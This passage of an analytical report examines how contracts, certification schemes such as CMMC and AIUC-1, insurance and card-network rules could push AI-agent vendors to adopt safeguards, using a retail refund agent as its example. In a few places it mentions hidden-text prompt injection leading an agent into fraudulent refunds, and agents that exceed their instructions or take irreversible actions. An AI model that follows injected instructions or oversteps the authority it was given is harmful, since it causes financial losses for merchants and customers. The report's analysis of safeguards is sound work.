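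A gap of 246 points is too large to be a difference of interpretation, but cases like this are weak evidence about the average contractor because they usually depend on an employee who knows the truth and is willing to sue. They are mainly useful as a deterrent, since an executive who signs a false score has to worry about every colleague who could expose it. Card networks have nothing equivalent, although Visa's fraud claim against Sally Beauty over its statement of compliance relied on a similar idea.

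### From attestation to certification

The department designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to replace many of these self-reports with outside checks. It has three levels, and Level 2 covers most contractors that hold the sensitive information. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the department expected about 37% of its suppliers to need Level 2. That share includes 35% that would need certification from an approved assessment firm and 2% that could assess themselves.

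The contracting rule became final on 10 September 2025 and was to take effect in phases, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). From 10 November 2025, new contracts could require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, affirmed by a senior company official. Outside certification at Level 2 was due to begin a year later. A contractor missing some controls could receive conditional status but had to close the gaps within 180 days.

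BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* reports that on 13 July 2026 the department announced a temporary suspension of its plan to make outside certification compulsory that November, and asked for comments on the scheme's future and its cost to small businesses. Assessment firms continued to certify contractors that wanted certification, and the older contract clause requiring the controls remained in force. Contractors facing only the first phase could still rely on their own assessments.

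The department would also have had trouble finding enough assessors. GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC* reported fewer than 100 approved firms and up to 70,000 contractors that might need them. Certificates last three years, so each firm would have to complete more than 230 assessments a year, about one every working day.

CMMC has therefore produced no evidence yet on whether outside certification improves contractors' security. Its design also repeats two weaknesses of PCI DSS. Contractors choose and pay their own assessors, an arrangement that encouraged false reports in Gujarat. Full assessments take place every three years, which leaves more time for controls to lapse than the card industry's annual audit does.

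### The three regimes compared

| Task | PCI DSS | Chip-card rule | CMMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the control | Twelve groups of requirements | Chip cards and chip terminals | Federal security standards at three levels |
| Bind the right party | Networks bind acquirers, which bind merchants | The same contracts decide who bears each loss | The department binds contractors, which bind subcontractors |
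| Verify performance | Questionnaires, scans and audits | Transaction data | Self-assessment, with outside certification suspended |
| Impose a consequence | Fines, post-breach charges and loss of card acceptance | A chargeback for each fraudulent payment | Loss of contracts and false-claims lawsuits |

The chip-card rule was the cheapest to enforce because it covered a single technology whose use was recorded in every payment. A similar rule could not have led merchants to adopt all twelve groups of PCI DSS requirements, because transaction data do not show whether a merchant trains its staff or reads its logs. A broad standard therefore needs some form of inspection.

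The Defense Department is better than the card networks at reaching its suppliers' suppliers because it uses flow-down clauses, which require a company to impose the same duty on its own subcontractors. If a main contract requires outside certification, any subcontractor that handles the sensitive information needs it too.

CMMC is weaker evidence than the chip-card rule for what private contracts can do. Its requirements reach contractors through contracts, but a federal regulation puts them there, and a federal statute, the False Claims Act, punishes false reports. If Congress repealed that act, the Defense Department could still cancel a contract, but contractors would risk much less by signing a false score.

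### Which agent harms and buyers are similar

Misdirected refunds are the agent harm most like counterfeit-card fraud. They can be frequent, each has an exact value, and the payment record shows which card received the money. A contract could make the vendor pay if its agent sent a refund to a card other than the original one because it lacked a control to prevent this. The retailer would pay if it had switched off a control the vendor supplied. The same rule would suit duplicate refunds and refunds above a spending cap.

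The retailer would still find it harder to collect than a card issuer does. If an agent sent forty refunds of $150 to the wrong cards in a month, the vendor would owe $6,000. A retailer paying the vendor $2,000 a month could withhold that month's fee, but would have to bill or sue the vendor for the other $4,000. The contract could solve this by requiring the vendor to leave a deposit.

Thieves would also look for a failure that, like a damaged chip, lets them bypass the control. If the control covered card refunds but the agent could issue gift cards when a refund failed, thieves would make refunds fail to get gift cards. The contract should therefore assign losses through these routes to the party able to close them, so that party has a reason to do so.

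Leaks of customer records resemble card breaches because they are rare and hard to value. Wrongly refused refunds may be as frequent as fraud, but they leave no disputed payment for a bank to reverse. For both kinds of harm, a buyer needs inspections or tests, as the Defense Department does.

Few buyers would have the department's power to demand such inspections. Government agencies come closest, perhaps along with the largest banks and hospital groups, if they account for enough of a vendor's revenue to make certification a condition of bidding. Even these buyers would need enough qualified assessors, and a private buyer could not offer whistleblowers a share of triple damages.

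An ordinary retailer could still copy the cheaper parts of CMMC. It could require a named executive to sign the vendor's test results, set a 180-day limit for fixing gaps and require the vendor to impose the same duties on its suppliers. The signature would be most useful if the contract also let the retailer see the underlying test records, because the retailer could then discover a false score without waiting for an employee to report it.

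## What contracts between AI vendors and business buyers now require

The standard contracts published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce leave the buyer responsible for most of what an agent produces or does, and limit the vendor's liability to roughly a year's fees. OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own models. Salesforce sells Agentforce, a range of agents for work such as customer service, which can run on other companies' models. A retailer that wanted signed test results or a deposit from its AI vendor would have to ask the vendor to change its standard contract.

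### Who answers for the agent's actions

Under the section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and is responsible for its actions. The customer must also set appropriate limits and review what the agent does. If the agent spends money, the customer is responsible for the transaction and must raise any error with the bank or payment provider. The section doesn't commit OpenAI to supplying a spending cap or an approval step.

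Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (May 2026) warns that generative AI output may be inaccurate or harmful and makes the customer responsible for its accuracy, safety and legality. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (undated) leave the customer to judge whether outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them.

This makes sense for permissions, which the retailer sets, but less sense for a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a receipt, because the retailer can't retrain the model.

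Customers also get little help if outsiders sue them. Anthropic and Salesforce promise to defend customers only against intellectual property claims, such as copyright, and OpenAI's cover for outputs is for the same kind of claim. If a refund agent leaked customer records and shoppers sued the retailer, these promises wouldn't apply. OpenAI withdraws its cover if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This gives buyers a contractual reason to keep those features on, but only to preserve their cover for intellectual property claims.

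### Liability limited to a year's fees

The limits in the table come from Anthropic's terms, Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. ConductAtlas tracks changes in companies' published terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of main agreement | In force from 1 January 2026 | Undated | 1 June 2026 |
| Limit on liability | Tied to twelve months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid for the service in the 12 months before the first incident |
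| Exceptions | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's fees | Indemnities | The customer's fees |

All three agreements also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, much like the clause that decided the Spec's case.

Such a limit weakens the vendor's incentive to add safety controls. In an invented example, a retailer pays $2,000 a month for its refund agent, so the vendor could owe it at most $24,000, a year's fees. A control that costs the vendor $5,000 a year would cut the yearly probability of a $200,000 fraud from 6% to 1%. It would prevent an expected loss of $10,000 a year but reduce the vendor's own expected liability by at most $1,200 (5% of $24,000). The limit would have to exceed $100,000, more than four years' fees, before this contract alone made the control worth its cost to the vendor.

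The result changes if the vendor can build the control once and use it for every customer. If the same $5,000 protected ten such retailers, the vendor would save up to $12,000. Low limits therefore most discourage safeguards that a vendor has to set up separately for each customer, such as adversarial testing against one shop's returns policy.

The vendor owes even this much only if it has broken a promise or a legal duty, and the contracts contain few promises about safety. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate. But Salesforce warrants that its services will work broadly as its documentation describes, and that it won't materially reduce their overall security or functionality during the subscription. A vendor could still weaken one control without reducing "overall" security, so a buyer that depends on a particular control would need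 to name it in the contract.

The remedy for breaking these Salesforce warranties is also small. If Salesforce doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of the customer's notice, the customer can end the contract and recover the fees it has prepaid for the rest of the term. A retailer that had paid $24,000 for the year and left after nine months would get back $6,000, regardless of the losses the agent had caused.

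Buyers get even less protection for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for these to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less.

### Audits, model changes and incidents

Anthropic's main terms give customers no right to audit its safeguards. They also do not require Anthropic to warn customers when a model's behaviour changes or to report incidents in which agents caused harm. The terms incorporate a separate data processing addendum, and Anthropic gives customers access to outside auditors' reports on its security.

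The duty to report problems falls more clearly on the buyer. Anthropic's customers must promptly tell the company if they believe someone has compromised their accounts, and Salesforce's customers must report unauthorised access.

In a 2025 version of its agreement, OpenAI promised to send an email if an update materially reduced what the service could do. That wouldn't necessarily cover the change a retailer should fear most, an update that made the agent more willing to approve doubtful refunds. Such an update would leave the agent's functions intact, and some users might consider it an improvement.

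Salesforce's agreement could discourage a buyer from running its own checks. It forbids customers from using the services for "monitoring their availability, performance or functionality", or for other benchmarking or competitive purposes. A court might read this as aimed at competitors, since it also covers competitive purposes. But a retailer that planned to test its agent with fake refund requests every month would be wise to get written permission first.

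The buyer would also have to put that permission in the right document. Salesforce treats any terms in a customer's purchase order as void, but the order form that both sides agree to takes precedence over the main agreement. A retailer could therefore bind Salesforce to the term "refunds may go only to the original card" by writing it into the order form, but not by writing it into a purchase order.

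### What buyers' lawyers recommend

Lawyers who advise buyers recommend much stronger terms. In October 2025, Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* described clauses that let a customer suspend an agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. Other clauses require the vendor to retrain a faulty model within a fixed period, or to run the agent alongside the existing process without affecting real decisions until it has proved reliable. The law firm called such clauses "emerging" and noted that vendors may prefer to share responsibility according to who controls each part of the process.

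Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (June 2026) covers a different supplier, the integrator that a company hires to build agents into its systems. It assumes that the company buys the AI tools separately, so even an excellent contract with the integrator would leave it subject to the tool vendors' terms. The firm recommends access to the agent's logs, the instructions it received, the model version it used and its test results, with fixed periods for keeping these records.

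Mayer Brown also points out that one successful test proves little, because an agent may respond differently the next time. It suggests setting a pass mark for a large set of test cases. Suppose a contract requires a refund agent to decide at least 99% of cases correctly. An agent that gets 2% wrong would have about a 40% chance of passing a test with 100 cases, but only about a 1% chance with 1,000.

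One of the firm's payment examples could reward an integrator for removing a safety control. If each second cut from a process's average time is worth $100 a month to the company, the contract might pay the integrator $50 of that. If human approval adds an average of 40 seconds to each refund, removing it would earn the integrator $2,000 a month. The contract would therefore need either a matching deduction for wrong refunds or a ban on removing the approval step.

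National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) goes further, advising buyers to ask for accurate outputs, adversarial testing rights, reports of safety incidents and model updates, and higher liability limits where the data are sensitive or the harm is foreseeable. If a vendor refuses to compensate customers for inaccurate or biased outputs, as the article predicts some will, it suggests that buyers use the refusal to bargain for human review instead. This could be a good trade for a retailer, since an employee who stops a mistaken $5,000 refund saves the retailer from having to recover the money.

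None of this advice shows what companies sign. Large customers probably negotiate better terms than the published ones, but outsiders rarely see them. Neither Salesforce nor its customers may disclose the terms of their agreements and order forms, including prices, without consent. This makes it hard for researchers to count how many contracts include a right to suspend an agent. It also stops a retailer from pointing out that a competitor obtained that right.

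### Can vendors make promises about unpredictable agents?

Vendors have a reason for caution besides bargaining power. If an agent's unwanted actions are as hard to foresee as Reed and colleagues argue, a vendor can't easily estimate the cost of promising to prevent them. Mayer Brown reports that integrators often resist broad guarantees of agents' behaviour because a failure may result from the customer's poor data, a change in another company's model or a decision made after the agent went into use.

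Reed and colleagues also doubt that buyers can get the information they need by contract. Besides confidentiality, they point out that the buyer has to know what to ask for and the supplier has to understand why it matters. They suggest that regulators could issue guidance on this. Their work received funding from Microsoft, which sells AI agents, but they take responsibility for the views.

Legal risk can also discourage monitoring. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors its AI closely produces evidence regulators can use against it, while one that monitors little can plausibly plead ignorance. A vendor, or a retailer that gave its agent careless permissions, might resist detailed logging for the same reason. A contract that made missing logs count against whoever should have kept them would remove much of the advantage of not keeping them.

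In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's unpredictability is no excuse, because the legal test is whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would occur. In published incidents, agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so a company that uses one should expect this. In their view, a responsible director could not approve an agent without some means of limiting and revoking its authority.

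They propose a system in which a register would link every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Contracts and other legal instruments, written partly in a form that computers can process, would set limits on the agent, and software would check each action against them as it happened. If the contract required human approval for refunds above $200, the software could stop an unapproved $250 refund before any money moved, so the retailer wouldn't need to discover the breach months later and sue.

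This would make contracts far more effective, but they would still depend on public law. Blycha and colleagues want governments to have a role in the register, and they warn of economic instability if states don't adopt such controls quickly enough. They list empirical validation and the system's legal basis among the open questions. The register's controls also wouldn't apply to unregistered agents.

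The two papers disagree less about narrow promises than about broad ones. Nobody can honestly guarantee that a language model will never follow instructions in hidden text, but a vendor can promise that its software will reject any refund to a new card, whatever the model outputs. A buyer that asks for the narrower promise gives the vendor less reason to use the model's unpredictability as an excuse.

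### Public buyers

Governments buy on a larger scale than most companies and can publish the terms they want. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public procurement teams, lists model clauses from the EU, the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies. The EU's clauses are voluntary and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. They leave matters such as liability and payment to the rest of the contract, so a city could adopt them in full and still accept a liability limit of one year's fees.

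According to the guide, a team that buys an off-the-shelf product can compare the vendor's terms with its own requirements, while a team that commissions a custom system can write those requirements into the contract. The guide also warns that demands vendors can't meet may delay negotiations or cause them to fail, and that even a very strict contract doesn't guarantee protection.

EU law also reaches suppliers outside the EU through their contracts with private buyers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. A Kenyan firm that supplies credit scores to a European lender, for example, might have to give warranties, accept audits and report incidents because the lender needs evidence of its own compliance. The paper draws on legal documents and business scenarios, so it shows how this pressure could arise but not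 how common it is. It also treats important duties for high-risk AI systems as having applied since August 2026, although EU legislators had postponed them. Much of the pressure for these contract clauses comes from the Act, so they might well weaken if legislators repealed it.

In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to write AI contracts that restrict vendors' use of government data for training, reduce dependence on a single vendor and allow continued testing. But federal buyers may still start from the vendor's terms. The reseller Carahsoft lists a Services Agreement that OpenAI wrote for federal sales, and Salesforce requires agencies to negotiate a written addendum if they want additional rights.

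A powerful buyer may also want fewer restrictions. In early 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans, which it said threatened civil liberties, and on fully autonomous weapons, for which it said current AI was not reliable enough. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

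In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. In early rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

In this dispute the vendor wanted the restrictions and the buyer wanted them removed, so giving buyers more power would not have added safeguards. Similarly, an ordinary retailer that cared mainly about fast refunds might press its vendor to switch off human approval, and a vendor that needed the business would probably agree.

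### Bargaining power along the supply chain

Several companies may stand between a retailer and the developer of the model it uses. Salesforce lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for Agentforce, and it obtains some of them through Microsoft or Amazon. Reed and colleagues describe this dependence on a few cloud and model providers as a risk to whole industries, because one failure could affect many firms at once.

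A vendor with several developers to choose from can threaten to switch, but switching may not improve its legal position. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar liability limits, and the protection each offers for outputs mainly covers intellectual property. Salesforce lets customers bring their own model, but it treats that model as an outside application and does not warrant it.

The published terms impose duties on customers more readily than on suppliers. Salesforce customers must follow the usage policies of whichever developer's model they use, and Salesforce can suspend or end the service if they violate them. Salesforce also requires its customers to use multifactor authentication, the kind of specific safeguard that PCI DSS contains. A model developer could likewise use its terms to require spending limits from every vendor that builds payment agents on its model.

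Buyers' lawyers also want duties to pass in the opposite direction, from the customer to the vendor and its subcontractors. The National Law Review article recommends that vendors bind their subcontractors to the customer's terms and accept responsibility for those subcontractors. It also advises buyers to settle who is responsible when a model developer's terms conflict with the customer's requirements. Flow-down clauses may not work with model developers. The Defense Department can insist that a contractor bind its subcontractors, but a small agent vendor has little chance of persuading OpenAI or Anthropic to accept a retailer's audit.

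Large intermediaries can get terms that few retailers could obtain alone. Salesforce reports that its customers' data is scanned for policy violations when it goes to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, or Anthropic's models on Amazon, but that the providers have agreed by contract not to otherwise keep or use it. These protections may still have limits, because Anthropic's standard terms let it keep and review customers' data for safety on models it designates, even if it had promised not to retain the data.

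The research project Loyal Agents points out that an agent vendor can accept limited duties to its customers even when the model developer accepts none. The vendor must then cover any losses it can't recover from the developer. Suppose a vendor pays a developer $200,000 a year and serves 100 retailers, and a faulty model update costs each retailer $10,000. If the vendor had promised to cover these losses, it would owe $1 million. It could recover at most $200,000 if the developer's liability was limited to a year's fees, and probably nothing if the developer had supplied the model "as is". A small vendor might go bankrupt, and the retailers would then bear the loss despite the vendor's promise.

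A retailer has much more bargaining power before it signs, when it can easily walk away. After subscribing to Salesforce, it normally can't cancel, reduce the quantity or recover its fees during the term. The subscription then renews for another year unless one side gives at least 30 days' notice, and a customer that reduces its subscription at renewal loses its earlier price per unit. Anthropic's customers can end the agreement at any time, but switching would still take work.

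The retailer should therefore negotiate the safeguards it wants before it connects the agent to its payment system. Anthropic can change its published terms on 30 days' notice, so the retailer would also need a signed amendment that later changes could not override.

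## Certificates, insurance and payment-network rules for AI agents

A retailer that negotiates alone has to write its own list of safeguards and work out how to check them. If many retailers asked for the same certificate, a vendor could earn it once and show it to all of them. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, is an attempt to create such a shared certificate. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with $15 million from investors, launched the standard in July 2025. The investors included a co-founder of Anthropic, where AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work.

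### What AIUC-1 covers

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas. The descriptions below follow *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited.

| Area | What the assessment looks for |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access controls and protection against leaks or unauthorised training on customers' data |
| Security | Adversarial testing, access controls, monitoring and defences against prompt injection |
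| Safety | Outside testing, monitoring and human review of harmful outputs |
| Reliability | Tests for invented answers and for unauthorised use of connected systems |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes, plans for failures and checks on suppliers |
| Society | Guardrails against cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security |

The hidden-text refund fraud would fall under both security, because it uses prompt injection, and reliability, because the agent would make an unauthorised payment.

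Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first collect the vendor's policies and technical documents and list what is missing. They help the vendor fill the gaps, then test the agent against attacks based on real threats. Finally, an accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, the auditor must review the agent's working code, settings and logs.

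The certificate lasts a year, but AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every quarter. A vendor that updates its model every month could still release two updates between tests. Quarterly testing is considerably better than a single annual check, though, because adversarial testing is the kind of repeated work that card merchants tended to let lapse. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

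Vendors can choose among several auditors. Sensiba lists itself, Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind, and the British standards body BSI offers an audit of vendors' policies and operational controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). New auditors start with provisional accreditation and must complete an observed audit before AIUC accredits them fully. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November.

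### Who has a certificate

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for customer service and sales, was the first company to insure its agents on the basis of AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The policy covers financial losses from invented answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist.

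ElevenLabs also sells a platform on which other companies build agents. The company estimates that an agent built on it can start up to 75% of the way to certification, and one customer certified an agent for property inquiries in four weeks. This could make safeguards much cheaper for small vendors, because ElevenLabs builds most of them once for all its customers.

More companies obtained certificates during 2026. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI tools for auditors, announced its certification in May. In August, KPMG (2026) announced the certification of an internal agent platform and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other certified companies. Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine, an accounting software company, was certified in November.

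These announcements show that well-known companies want the certificate, but they omit the number of certificates issued and any information about agents that failed. Their test counts are also hard to compare. KPMG reports more than 900 tests, while Sensiba describes thousands of adversarial prompts for every certificate. Both may be right if one test can contain several prompts. A buyer needs to know how many tests the agent failed and how badly. KPMG disclosed that testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive.

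Other organisations have begun to recognise AIUC-1. Since July 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance has let certified companies display a mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers, which buyers use to compare security (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, agreed to offer an assurance certification with AIUC, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's general security controls.

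Customers could do more for the standard than either body. AIUC has a consortium of more than 250 security executives from large companies. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium, lists JPMorgan, Oracle and Salesforce among the members. KPMG's announcement describes the consortium as shaping the standard and mentions no promise to buy only certified agents. If a few of the largest members made that promise, a vendor without a certificate couldn't sell agents to any of them. But Salesforce also sells agents, so it has reasons to want a standard that its own products can pass.

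### Zeltser and Korman's criticisms

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested an agent's controls, but also identifies several weaknesses in the scheme.

The standard doesn't define "AI agent," so the vendor decides which of its products to certify and which tools and data to include. A vendor might certify its refund agent's conversations with customers and leave out the connection to the payment system, where a mistake costs money. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

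The vendor also chooses its auditor, and Zeltser warns that auditors competing for repeat business may offer to make the process fast and easy. False reports by factory auditors in Gujarat show how serious this problem can become. AIUC-1 partly limits the problem because AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a vendor can look for an auditor who will review its policies leniently, but not for easier technical tests.

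That protection depends on AIUC being strict, and AIUC has several reasons not to be. It writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Zack Korman, whose argument Zeltser cites, sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC also has a conflict because it helps vendors fix gaps, so a failed test would reflect badly on its own advice. It accredits the auditors too, whereas independent bodies accredit the auditors who certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

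Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents.

### How much of the risk does AIUC keep?

The founders' reply works only if AIUC bears enough of the losses. Let F be the profit from passing a vendor that ought to fail, D the resulting increase in expected insurance claims, and r the share of those claims that AIUC pays. Leniency costs AIUC more than it earns if

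r × D > F

Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from a lenient pass that raises the yearly probability of a $2 million claim by five percentage points. Expected claims rise by $100,000. If AIUC pays the full amount, it loses $50,000 on the pass. If it pays 10%, or $10,000, it makes a profit of $40,000. In this invented example, AIUC's own losses give it reason to be strict only if it keeps more than half of the risk.

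AIUC probably doesn't carry all of the insured risk. In ElevenLabs' announcement, Kvist said that "leading insurers" were offering the cover, and TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the policy. *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with Kvist's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a Schellman auditor, links the scheme to Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. None of these sources gives AIUC's share of the risk.

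Outside insurers could supply the missing discipline. If they pay 90% of the claims, they have good reason to compare those claims with AIUC's test results and stop backing its policies if certified agents do badly. But serious claims may take years to arrive, long after companies have paid for certification. AIUC has also raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*), and its investors presumably want the number of certificates to grow quickly.

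The founders' argument also covers only harms that lead to claims. AIUC pays no claims for a certified vendor that buys no insurance. If an insured refund agent wrongly turned away honest customers, few of them would sue, so the insurer would pay out little. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing the share of risk it keeps, the proportion of agents that fail and the claims on those that pass.

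### The case for insurers as enforcers

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue more broadly for insurance as a source of safeguards. Four of the 37 authors, including Trout, work at AIUC, and others work at insurers and brokers that could sell such insurance. The rest include researchers at universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. Not every author endorses every claim.

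An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes saves money when the agent makes fewer of them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask about safeguards before offering cover, require adversarial tests and charge less for safer systems. Insurers could monitor controls during the policy with help from model suppliers. They could also refuse to settle a major claim until the policyholder provided a forensic report, which would help insurers learn from each failure.

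Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but agents change too quickly for this. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims involve much less capable agents. They propose using test results instead. AIUC's founders made the same argument in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. An insurer can run thousands of simulated attacks quickly but has to wait for real accidents.

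Insurance can also weaken safety, because an insured vendor no longer bears the whole loss. Suppose a control costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly probability of a $1 million loss from 6% to 2%, preventing an expected loss of $40,000 a year.

| Vendor's insurance | What the control saves the vendor each year | Does the vendor buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at the same price for everyone | Nothing | No |
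| Full cover, with a $20,000 discount for the control | $20,000 | No |
| Full cover, with a $40,000 discount for the control | $40,000 | Yes |

The insurer therefore has to recognise the control and reward it almost fully, or make it a condition of cover. If it does neither, insurance makes a vendor that could pay for the loss itself less careful than it would have been uninsured.

Much of today's market resembles the second row. Trout and colleagues find that most insurance for agents' mistakes is "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers collect no extra premium for the risk and give no discount for reducing it. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only a fifth of businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some of that difference may come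 from the wording, since "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature".

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Under an exclusion, a vendor that can pay its own losses has to bear them, as in the first row of the table, so it has a strong incentive to buy the control.

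More than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers, so a single faulty model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses until they can estimate them. Under that exclusion, a vendor whose refund agent failed after a bad model update might recover nothing from its insurer and at most a year's fees from the developer.

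They still think insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data on incidents and agree on standards. Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. The comparison is encouraging, but an electrical appliance that passes a safety test stays much the same after it is sold, while an agent can change with the next update.

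### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and data breaches, and its supporters also expected it to make companies more secure. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers adjusted their prices for a company's security, while others charged a flat rate that gave customers no reason to improve their security.

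*Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly concluded that insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers and businesses had hoped. Both studies are qualitative, so they can't show how many attacks insurance prevented.

After ransomware claims rose around 2020, many insurers began to require multifactor authentication before offering cover, which gave companies that needed insurance a strong reason to install it. This suggests that insurers can enforce a specific control when they have already lost money and can easily check for it. An insurer could easily check for a $200 cap on an AI agent's refunds, but would find it much harder to verify continuous adversarial testing from a questionnaire.

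Dattani recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that insurers and their customers spent years in court over whether older, vaguely worded policies covered computer failures. A retailer that relies on its vendor's insurance should therefore ask whether the policy names AI agents and whether it excludes failures of the underlying model.

### Rules for agents that spend money

Card networks are developing ways for agents to shop on people's behalf. On 17 September 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that a person can give to an agent (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). The cardholder can set a spending limit, restrict the agent to certain shops or require approval before each purchase. A careful retailer would want similar controls on a refund agent.

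A virtual card of this kind uses tokens, which are substitute card numbers that work only under set conditions. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy one pair of $120 shoes and gives it a card with a $150 limit. If the agent tries to buy three pairs for $360, the network can decline the payment regardless of the language model's output.

Networks also want to know which agent is making a payment. When Mastercard announced its Agent Pay programme in April 2025, it said agents would have to be registered and verified before they could pay. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published that October, lets an agent attach a digital signature to its requests so that a shop can tell it from a malicious bot.

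All of these are conditions for using particular products, so they don't automatically apply to every agent that pays by card. Visa's main shopping product, Intelligent Commerce, was still being deployed in September. A shared system for identifying agents was at an earlier stage, and Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were still working on it (Adams, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, 2026). The networks are competing to control the rules for authorising agents, according to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026). That competition could let vendors choose easier rules, an option merchants never had with PCI DSS.

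The PCI Security Standards Council published principles for using AI in payment systems in 2025. They are guidance and add no requirements to PCI DSS, so a merchant can't fail an audit just for ignoring them. PCI DSS is binding, but it sets no limits on refunds or an agent's purchases.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Mastercard keeps a record, called Verifiable Intent, of who authorised an agent and what it was allowed to buy. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for one pair of shoes and it buys three, spending an extra $240 but staying within the card's $500 limit. The purchase would go through, and the record would show that the shopper had asked for one pair, but it wouldn't by itself settle who pays for the other two. When Sataua asked who would be responsible in such a case, Mastercard referred back to the record and didn't name anyone. It did promise shoppers the same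 protections as in other card purchases.

Several banks' account terms are clearer about who is responsible. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the bank updated its online terms in November 2026 to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do with their money. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) describes similar positions at Citi, PNC and Citizens. Account terms already bind customers, unlike the networks' proposals, but consumer protection law can override those terms.

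Such terms put the loss on customers, who can set a limit but can't repair the agent. They may make customers more cautious about which agents they use, and that would put some pressure on vendors. Shoppers already seem wary. In a survey Sataua cites, only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions set in advance. But customers can't easily compare agents' safety, and most would probably learn about the term only after a loss.

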